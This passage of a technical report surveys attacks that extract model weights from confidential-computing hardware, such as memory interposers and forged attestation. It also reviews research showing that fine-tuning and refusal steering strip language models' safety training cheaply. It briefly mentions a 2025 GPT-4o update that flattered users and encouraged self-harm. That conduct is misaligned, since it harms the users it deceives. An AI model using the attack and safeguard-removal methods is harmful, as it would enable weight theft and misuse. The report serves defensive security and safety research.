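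OPAQUE's hardware runs used cloud companies' servers, where the customer cannot easily touch the chips. Chips in a customer's own building are harder to protect. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a genuine chip can sign false statements that look valid to the broker. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem.

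### What phones, cars and robots use

Phone makers routinely use enclaves for face data and video, but there is little public evidence that they use them for language models. Wang and colleagues describe TZ-LLM as the first attempt to protect a language model on a device with TrustZone, though a manufacturer could have done so without publishing it. Google did not protect SafetyCore's image filter this way, since researchers found it unencrypted in 2025.

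Apple uses attestation for AI on its servers. *From Models to Services* describes how Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the phone, combines attestation with published software images and keeps no data between requests. These measures protect users from whoever runs the servers, but they don't show how well the weights on an iPhone are protected from the phone's owner.

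Tesla's driving computer is closer to the designs in this section because it decrypts its weights only in secure memory. However, the Berlin researchers found a readable key in a supporting processor. TZ-LLM avoids this weakness by giving the model key only to software inside the enclave.

Much less is public about robots. The best evidence is Naskar's experiment on one of the NVIDIA edge computers that many robots use. Administrator rights were enough to copy the weights. A robot maker that relies on such a computer's default settings probably has no enclave protecting its model.

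## Physical attacks on secure enclaves and what manufacturers promise

Server enclaves, unlike TrustZone, encrypt whatever the processor writes to its memory chips, so someone who taps the connection to those chips should see only scrambled data. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that get around this encryption without breaking the cipher. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

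The attacks concern three enclave technologies. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines.

### What the encryption leaves out

Current server enclaves encrypt data but lack two protections that a complete design would include. They do not conceal whether a value has appeared before, and they do not let the processor check that the data it reads back is the latest version.

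Their encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address gives the same scrambled result until the key changes. The address is part of the calculation, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own servers, so identical data at two addresses looks different. But repeats at one address are visible. Suppose an enclave stores four values in turn at the same address:

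| Value stored | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that varies with every write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4E | 4E |
| 1 | A7 | 91 |
| 0 | 4E | C8 |
| 0 | 4E | 3D |

In the middle column, anyone can see that the first, third and fourth values match. An observer who knows that the first was 0 can read the rest.

This is a serious problem for software that signs messages. Such software often processes its secret key a few bits at a time and uses those bits to choose which entry to fetch from a table. An observer who has recorded what each encrypted entry looks like can recognise every fetch and reconstruct the key.

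Weights are a harder target because they stay the same after the model loads, so each address holds a single value and the observer has nothing to compare it with. A 16-byte block also holds 32 weights of 4 bits each, far too many combinations to list. Even so, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. It is usually easier, though, to steal the key that signs attestation statements. The thief can then sign a statement that describes an ordinary computer as an approved machine, and the developer's server will send the model to it.

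A freshness check confirms that data is current. Suppose a record in protected memory allows the server's operator to inspect a virtual machine, and trusted firmware overwrites it to forbid inspection. If the new data never reaches the memory chip, the old record stays there and still decrypts correctly. Without a freshness check, the processor acts on it.

Manufacturers gave up these guarantees to protect more memory. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but supported only 512 MB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the server version as a step back that raised the limit to 1 TB. A model of several gigabytes would not have fitted in the older, safer version.

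### Four attacks on the memory connection

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap in September 2025. Their interposer reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that anyone with physical access to the server could build one from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The team recovered the key that SGX uses to sign attestation statements.

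An engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company, reviewed these attacks in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* and put the time for WireTap at under 45 minutes. The WireTap team used a forged statement to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted members. A developer who releases weights to any machine with a valid statement would be vulnerable to the same attack.

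Battering RAM, from a different group, appeared at the same time and interferes with memory traffic instead of only observing it. It makes two addresses point to the same location in a memory chip, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. The interposer cost less than $50, according to the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025). It let the attacker read and change the contents of SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

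WireTap and Battering RAM work only with DDR4, an older kind of server memory. In October 2025, TEE.fail, by the WireTap team, extended passive listening to DDR4's successor, DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of the listening equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000. They also needed control of the operating system to make the data they wanted pass through the one memory connection they could observe.

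Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation keys from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. According to a review by an engineer at Ritual, this took about 15 minutes. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. They did this with a feature turned on that hides encrypted memory from the host's software but cannot stop someone from reading the data off the wires.

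The attack affected NVIDIA's GPUs indirectly. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, alongside a forged statement from the main processor. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running without enclave protection. The researchers did not report breaking a GPU's encryption or extracting its signing key.

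DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness. Its interposer drops selected writes without the processor detecting the failure. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the parts at $159, excluding assembly and research. The attacker must control the server's operating system and its BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine, and needs one short visit to install the interposer, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

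The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to actively interfere with DDR5 memory. TEE.fail had to slow the memory to keep up, which an operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the missing writes to access any address in memory. They could then switch another customer's virtual machine into a debugging mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original data, so its attestation looked unchanged. Each attempt to switch on the debugging mode had a 50% chance of success. They could also make their own malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

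TDX has an optional stronger mode that adds a cryptographic check on memory. It blocks the attack on another customer's machine but not the forged attestation. The mode therefore does little to protect a model developer, because a thief with a forged attestation can request the weights.

All four attacks require control of the server's software as well as access to its memory modules.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the researchers broke | Risk to model weights |
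|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | A developer could send weights to a fake enclave |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | SGX memory, SEV-SNP attestation | An attacker could read weights in SGX memory or obtain them with a false statement |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys, signing keys inside SEV-SNP, the link between processor and GPU attestation | A developer could send weights to a machine with no protection |
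| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | TDX memory and attestation, integrity of SEV-SNP memory | An attacker could copy weights from a TDX machine's memory or obtain them with a false statement |

The researchers report taking keys, reading memory and forging statements, but not stealing a company's model. Weights are still directly at risk, because an attacker who can read an enclave's memory can read a model in it, and copying several gigabytes requires no new technique.

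### Attacks that need no interposer

Some attackers don't need physical access to the server. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) described two attacks on SEV-SNP that whoever controls the host computer can carry out. *Mior* (2026), the research team's page, classifies Mior as software-only, although the attacker needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has.

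When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table that records who owns each part of memory. The Mior team, at ETH Zurich, diverted some of those writes to a graphics card it controlled. The server started without errors, but part of the real table was never filled in. The team could then alter the memory protections, switch on debugging for a protected virtual machine and read or change its contents. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's fingerprint into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation described the harmless software.

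Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine by reading data that the processor had failed to clean up. A key that unlocks a stored model would be vulnerable in the same way if it passed through the same part of the processor. The researchers tested only one processor, from AMD's latest generation, and consider the previous two generations potentially affected.

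Mior requires control of both the BIOS and the hypervisor. In a cloud, only the operator or an intruder with deep access to its systems has that control. A customer who hosts a developer's model in its own building has it from the start.

However, AMD can repair these flaws with software updates. It dated its first fixes 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers the remaining software for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, and to release fixes for embedded chips after that. A developer can then refuse to send weights to machines that have not installed the update. No update can repair the encryption that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit, because it is built into the processor.

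Attackers can also abuse attestation without breaking into any chip by relaying it, as in the NVIDIA case. They forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and pass back its answer, and the random number in the challenge does not prevent this. The verifier learns that a protected machine exists, but not whether that machine is the one requesting the weights. Preventing this attack requires tying the attestations from the processor and the GPU to each other and to the encrypted connection that will carry the model.

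Even an accurate attestation does not show where the machine is. The Ritual engineer notes that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its TDX virtual machines and run it at home on genuine Intel hardware. The resulting attestation looks just like one from a Google data centre, because Google does not add its own signature.

### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposers work. Intel wrote in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this type. AMD offered no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), also because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". A month earlier, AMD had taken the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

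AMD's handling of Mior shows which attacks the company takes responsibility for fixing. These include attacks through the hypervisor or BIOS, which its published threat model treats as hostile. If the same host instead attacks by installing a $50 circuit board, AMD considers the fix someone else's responsibility.

Critics find this line artificial. Schneier regards physical access as exactly what enclaves should withstand. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing should protect data "even from the cloud provider", which can open its own servers. They list other people who might get a few minutes with a machine, including contractors, anyone who handles it during delivery, and officials with legal powers to demand access.

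Chuang and colleagues partly blame the people who use enclaves. Manufacturers designed server enclaves for data centres and left physical security to the operator. Many blockchain projects then used them to avoid trusting operators, and let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere. Shipping a secret model to a customer's building creates the same problem, because the model must be kept secret from the customer, who controls physical security there.

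The manufacturers' position is more reasonable for a large data centre than it first sounds. The Ritual engineer describes guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control at Google's sites, and says that planting an interposer there would involve several people who could expose the plot. The review also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that enclaves should not aim to remove the need to trust the host. In her view, they are useful because they make it too expensive for a provider to hand over customers' data.

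Neither argument helps much when the customer is the suspected thief. The protections Intel and AMD say they offer don't cover this attacker, whom a developer that ships weights has most reason to fear. The enclave still protects the weights from the customer's software and most of its staff. That may be enough if the customer is a hospital that would risk its reputation and its contract by stealing them.

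The Ritual engineer observes that adding operators makes a wrong result easier to detect, because one honest operator can flag it, but makes a shared secret harder to keep. If 50 customers each receive the same weights, the developer relies on even the least trustworthy of them to keep the weights secret.

### How far this applies to devices

An AI server on a customer's premises most closely matches the setup in these experiments. It typically has removable DDR5 modules, and its owner controls the BIOS, the operating system and the room it is in.

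Most of the model may sit in the GPU's own memory, which these interposers do not access. But the developer still has to send the weights there, and the owner can attack the step at which the developer decides whether to send them. A stolen attestation key is especially useful for this, because Chuang and colleagues could use the one they extracted to sign false statements for any computer. An outsider might buy one genuine server, extract its key and request models intended for other people, unless the developer has a list of approved machines.

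De Meulemeester and colleagues tell owners of everyday laptops and phones that they need not worry about their data. That advice concerns the owner's own data, which the owner has little reason to attack their phone to get. A developer hiding model weights from the owner faces a different risk, because someone who managed to tap a TrustZone phone's unencrypted memory could read the weights without the tricks that server attacks require.

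On phones, the connection to the memory is hard to reach. Phone makers solder the memory in place, often directly on top of the processor, so there is no socket for an interposer. Many small edge computers also have soldered memory. Attacking soldered memory takes more skill and equipment, though one of Schneier's readers expected someone to make a clip that attaches to a soldered chip's pins. Such a clip would work only where the pins are accessible, and they often aren't when the chips are stacked.

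Researchers have already used interposers on laptops, although not to steal models. *Hello Again* (2026) attacked a Framework Laptop 13 by placing a custom board on the connection to a small storage chip. That chip has a counter to stop anyone from restoring old security data. The researchers defeated the counter and could then guess Windows Hello PINs by brute force. As in DDRop, the computer accepts stale data as current.

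Personal computers may not encrypt their memory at all. In June 2026, *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an AMD firmware update had quietly disabled memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors but not on the professional versions. Four days later, AMD said it would restore the feature on Ryzen 9000 chips in July, according to *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026). Even when it is on, this kind of encryption mainly hinders someone who removes or taps the memory chips, and it would not hide a model from the computer's operating system.

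Darkbloom, a project by Eigen Labs, runs AI models on other people's Apple computers and tries to keep secrets from the owners. It stores keys in Apple's secure enclave, but relies on the operating system's restrictions instead of encrypted memory to keep the owners out. The Ritual engineer compares this to trusting that nobody can break into a locked-down software container from its host machine, which is much weaker than the promise made for server enclaves.

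### Remedies

The most direct remedy is stronger encryption. A processor could encrypt the same data differently on every write and keep a protected record of which version of each block is current, but both changes need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

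Software can help a little. An article quoted by one of Schneier's readers suggests adding a changing 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption, so that repeated values no longer look alike. This doubles the memory needed, but since weights rarely change, a designer could save space by protecting only keys and other small secrets this way. An unchecked counter would not stop DDRop, however, because an old block would still decrypt correctly.

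Moving the memory inside the processor's package removes the exposed connection, so an attacker would have to open the package without destroying it. Many server GPUs already have their memory there, which is one reason the published attacks went through the main processor instead. But the owner cannot add memory later or replace a faulty module, which is why server makers like sockets. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that an enclave has no reasonable way to prove that its memory is soldered. A developer who relies on packaged memory would face a similar problem unless every processor of that model has its memory in the package.

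Developers can also restrict which machines receive their weights. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to require proof that a machine was in a trusted data centre, or to approve individual processors. Intel has specified a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. Intel had not released the tools for it when the Ritual engineer wrote the review. Proof of Cloud sends witnesses to confirm who holds the hardware. These measures would stop a stranger with a second-hand server, but on a customer's premises the person vouching for the machine may be the one trying to steal the weights.

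Tamper-detecting enclosures deal with that customer more directly. Banks and certificate authorities keep valuable keys in hardware security modules, sealed units that detect drilling or opening and erase their keys. A similar enclosure around an AI server could erase the model key as soon as someone tried to fit an interposer, leaving only an encrypted file. But an AI server is harder to seal than a small, cool security module, because it needs a lot of air or liquid cooling and every opening for that cooling gives an attacker a way in. A robot's enclosure would also have to distinguish an attack from a knock or an authorised repair, because a false alarm would disable the robot until the developer released a new key.

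*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was adding a defence for the back of the chip, the side through which laboratories often probe a circuit. This defence protects secrets inside the chip but would not by itself protect a memory connection outside it.

Some researchers want to avoid storing a key. Their chips would regenerate it when needed from tiny manufacturing differences, which probing tends to destroy. The Ritual engineer describes developing such a signing chip as a four-year programme, and a complete enclave built on the same principles is still at the planning stage.

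## What exposed weights mean for safety training

Someone who extracts a language model from a device gets the developer's trade secret and, if they can retrain the weights, can also weaken the model's safety training. That training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules by adjusting the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills.

### Where a model's safeguards are

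A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which is how the model gets most of its knowledge. Safety training comes later and is much shorter. The developer trains the model on examples of refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it usually turns down harmful requests.

Safety training can leave harmful knowledge in place, as a simplified example shows. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a lead of 3 points makes one token about 20 times as likely as another. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the only two options are "Here", which scores 5, and "Sorry", which scores 2. The model then starts to answer about 95% of the time. Safety training might raise the score for "Sorry" to 9, so that the model refuses about 98% of the time. The weights that would have produced the rest of the answer may barely have changed,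 and training that lowers the score for "Sorry" back to 2 makes the model answer again.

Real safety training affects more than the first word, but researchers have found a similar pattern. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities.

Developers also put safeguards outside the weights. Software on the device can filter questions and answers, or limit the model to a few tasks such as summarising messages. If the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can also monitor its use, ban accounts and replace a faulty version. The table shows what happens to each safeguard when someone copies the weights to another machine, and when the person holding the model tries to disable the safeguard.

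| Safeguard | Where it is | Survives copying? | Survives tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Weights | Yes | Rarely |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Weights | Yes | For longer, but not indefinitely |
| Filters and task limits | Software on the device | No, the thief leaves them behind | No, if the owner has full software control |
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer's server | No | No, if the model can run offline |
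| Updates and withdrawal | Developer's server | No, they reach only the original device | No, if the owner can block them |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that external filters are trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Once the weights are on another machine, only the safeguards in the weights remain.

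### How easily refusals come off

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat to remove its refusals, using one GPU and less than $200. Meta had invested heavily in safety training for Llama 2-Chat, but the retrained version refused only about 1% of harmful requests. It performed about as well as before on two tests of general ability.

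Other teams reported similar results that year. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one found that even fine-tuning on harmless material could weaken refusals. Another removed refusals from a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, but a developer can monitor or close that service.

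Newer models still have this problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, about the range that phones and small computers can run. Five had extra defences against tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

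Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, one model with 32 billion weights and one with 70 billion were about as vulnerable.

The limit on lost ability matters because researchers who measure only refusals could mistake a damaged model for a serious threat, even if it is of little use to anyone. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and maximised compliance alone, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

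A model that has been tampered with can still carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models as agents in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*. The unaltered models refused 29% to 85% of harmful tasks, while the altered ones refused 0% to 3%. An altered version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b completed 73% of the harmful tasks. The alterations left the models' general knowledge and accuracy in using tools largely unchanged.

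How much this matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that removing safeguards left models' knowledge largely intact, although the quality of their answers sometimes fell. The gap in dangerous abilities between original and altered models grew with model size. Someone who alters a small phone model therefore gains less than someone who alters a large model, even though the small one may be just as easy to alter.

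Many people who use altered models did none of this work themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center study of terrorist misuse, found in tests that models altered in this way had almost no guardrails left.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove. The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the 2024 paper on TAR, called it the first method to withstand the rigorous tests used in the paper and concluded that progress on tamper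 resistance was possible.

Later tests weakened that claim. Hossain and colleagues compared an ordinary 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 with versions that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, including TAR and CRL. CRL is meant to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | General test score before tampering | Worst harmfulness score after tampering |
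|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | About 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR reduced the harm, but it also lowered the model's general test score by more than half before any attack. The model lost some of those points by not answering in the requested format and the rest by answering incorrectly. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier re-tests, which also found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

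TAR's difficulties are typical of the field. Researchers measure tamper resistance partly in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

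One reason for the difference is that a defence can stop the attacks its designers expected and still fail against others. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past TAR and another defence without fine-tuning, raising the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that people running a small model on their own machine may not need to change its weights, so resistance to retraining is an incomplete test.

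The defences may still be useful against weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues tuned one called Booster against a deliberately limited attack. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. The tuned defences were largely ineffective against a full-strength attack. They might help a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it for a product, but they are unlikely to stop a determined thief.

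Better measurement could at least prevent exaggerated claims about defences. Most tests check a model only before and after an attack. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, tracks the model's safety and abilities throughout the retraining, and it also found failures in existing defences. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make them difficult to remove.

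### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training text. If a model never learned the material, removing its refusals cannot reveal it, so an attacker has to teach it to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text on biology topics that could have beneficial or harmful uses. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about the filtered topics, which served as a safe stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

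The researchers then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest rival defences, which suppresses knowledge the model already has.

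This barrier is still modest in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two server GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, but they think suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the dataset covers only the safer stand-in topics.

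The filtered models could still use information on the missing topics when it was supplied with the question, as it might be if the model could search the web. Making the models more resistant to retraining would not prevent this. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information. The danger may be smaller than it sounds, because someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help.

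Filtering training data seems to keep models from acquiring knowledge but not tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes less robust to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be offensive or compliant from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents. Their evidence is limited to one field, multiple-choice questions and models that were less capable than others of similar size.

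OpenAI had less success with a milder version. Before training gpt-oss, its 2025 family of open-weight models, the company filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as the other model. Halving the data may leave enough for a model to learn from.

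Filtering training data could suit many devices. A car's voice assistant has little need for advanced virology, so its developer could filter broadly without making the product worse. Filtering is harder for a general assistant on a phone, because its users may include biology students. The developer also has to decide what to filter before training, and a company that builds on someone else's open-weight model inherits whatever knowledge that model already contains.

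### Testing for the worst case

No known defence is reliable, so a developer can instead assess how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. In that assessment, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but unable to build an equally good model from scratch.

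The researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. Mild adjustments were enough to reduce refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it became more capable. Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, and most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

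Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 slightly on one biology test and did worse on the rest. In outside biology tests, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

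This test is much more informative than counting refusals in the released model. It can still underestimate the danger, because an attacker with better tools, or one working a year later, might make the same model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited and their tools simple. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that worst-case assessments of open-weight models should include malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

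Models shipped in devices don't fit neatly into either of the usual categories, open-weight and private. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do through fine-tuning. They accept that a developer can judge a private model as it will run, with its fixed instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. A company that keeps its phone model's weights secret might reasonably assess it as a private model.

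If someone then extracts the weights, they have the model without the rest of the product that was assessed. The assessment might show that a phone assistant is safe when it can only summarise messages and a filter checks every answer, but neither restriction comes with the copied weights. A developer relying on such an assessment also needs good evidence that the weights will stay private, and that evidence is weak for most of the devices examined so far. Testing the model as though its weights were public avoids this problem and could cost far less than OpenAI's exercise, since device models are much smaller.

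### What is different about a device's model

The concern here is that tampering could remove refusals from language models, including those that robots and vehicles use to interpret instructions. Some other models on devices, such as Google's SafetyCore image filter, have no refusal behavior to remove.

Small language models are cheap to retrain. The computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so if Lermen and colleagues' $200 was enough to retrain a model with 70 billion weights, similar training on 4 billion would cost about $11. For models stored on devices, extracting the weights is likely to be the main expense.

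Quantization is not much of an obstacle either. Lermen and colleagues removed refusals from quantized models. An unusual format, such as the 2-bit weights Apple described in 2025, might take extra work to convert. Quantization can also weaken safeguards by itself, according to Casper and colleagues, so a developer needs to test the quantized model that customers will receive as well as the original.

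Preventing changes to the stored weights doesn't necessarily protect refusals. Signature checks can stop a device from loading an altered model, but a thief who can read the weights can alter a copy on another computer. Lermen and colleagues removed refusals with an adapter, so fixing the weights in silicon, as Taalas does, may not help if the chip accepts adapters. Coalson and colleagues showed that an attacker who can neither read nor edit the weights may still be able to weaken refusals through bit flips.

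A device maker can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless material made them more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A robot company that adapts a language model to its own machines should repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the base model passed them.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake for every user. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

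An update can replace the whole model on most users' devices, but it doesn't change copies that someone has already extracted.

The developer may also not know that an extracted copy exists. A company that publishes weights knows when they became public and can prepare for misuse from then on. A thief who reads a model from a phone's memory may leave no trace, and the developer might find out only when the copy appears online or someone misuses it.

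Marking the weights, as THEMIS does, could help a developer recognise a stolen model even after someone has altered it, if the mark survives the alterations. Developers could also use the statistical tests that Casper and colleagues describe for the same purpose, since these can show whether two models were trained independently. Identifying a copy might support a lawsuit or persuade a website to remove it, but it would not restore the model's refusals or delete copies that people have stored privately.

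### From extraction to removal

The extraction studies discussed earlier did not try to remove a language model's refusals. The studies that removed refusals started with weights that developers had published or access that a developer had provided. The claim that someone could extract a model's weights from a device and then remove its refusals is therefore an inference from separate experiments.

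Findings about retraining downloadable models probably also apply to models extracted from devices, because retraining works the same way whether the weights came from a download page or a phone's memory. The practical difficulty is making the copied file usable, which is much easier when the product uses a well-known public design.

No such link appears in these studies, but that is weak evidence about what people have done privately, because someone who extracted a model to misuse it would have no reason to publish the work.

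## Whether exposed device models spread new capabilities

According to the marginal-risk argument, a stolen model adds little danger when an equally good one is free to download. Whether that is true depends on the model, because those on devices range from small phone assistants to full-size commercial models running on a customer's own server.

### Phone assistants and their free equivalents

Gemini Nano 4 is the easiest case to judge because Google has published its two base models. The Next Web (2026) reports that both run on phones, Raspberry Pi computers and NVIDIA's Jetson boards, and that their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and sell them. Someone who extracted Gemini Nano 4 would therefore gain only Google's changes to the base models, which Google describes as optimisation for performance and quality on Android. Those changes are worth something to a rival phone maker but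 would give a criminal almost no new capabilities.

Apple's models are harder to compare because Apple does not publish their weights. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple has not disclosed benchmark results for its 20-billion-weight model. It also reports that Apple distilled its 2026 models from Google's Gemini models, which means Apple trained them to imitate a larger model's answers. Distillation can make a small model unusually good for its size.

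Even so, the model uses only 1 to 4 billion of its weights at a time, and the free Gemma 4 family includes models with 26 billion and 31 billion weights. Apple's earlier models had mixed results in human evaluations against models of similar or greater size, according to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*. A free model probably matches Apple's new model in general ability, but Apple has released no figures that would show whether it does.

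Comparing models of the same size also overstates the value of the stolen one. A phone's memory limits which models it can run, but a thief who has moved the weights to another computer could run a much larger public model there instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises on its *Open-weight models* page an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the world's best models within a year or less. Phone models are smaller still. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) tested the Gemini Nano model in Chrome and found it far weaker than large frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time).

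An attacker may not need to copy a model to misuse it. Fleshman and Lucas simulated an intrusion in which the attacker had already compromised a computer and used Chrome's model on that computer to assist the attack.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A copied frontier model, by contrast, could spread new capabilities, because few other models are as good. Researchers usually measure its advantage in time, by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model.

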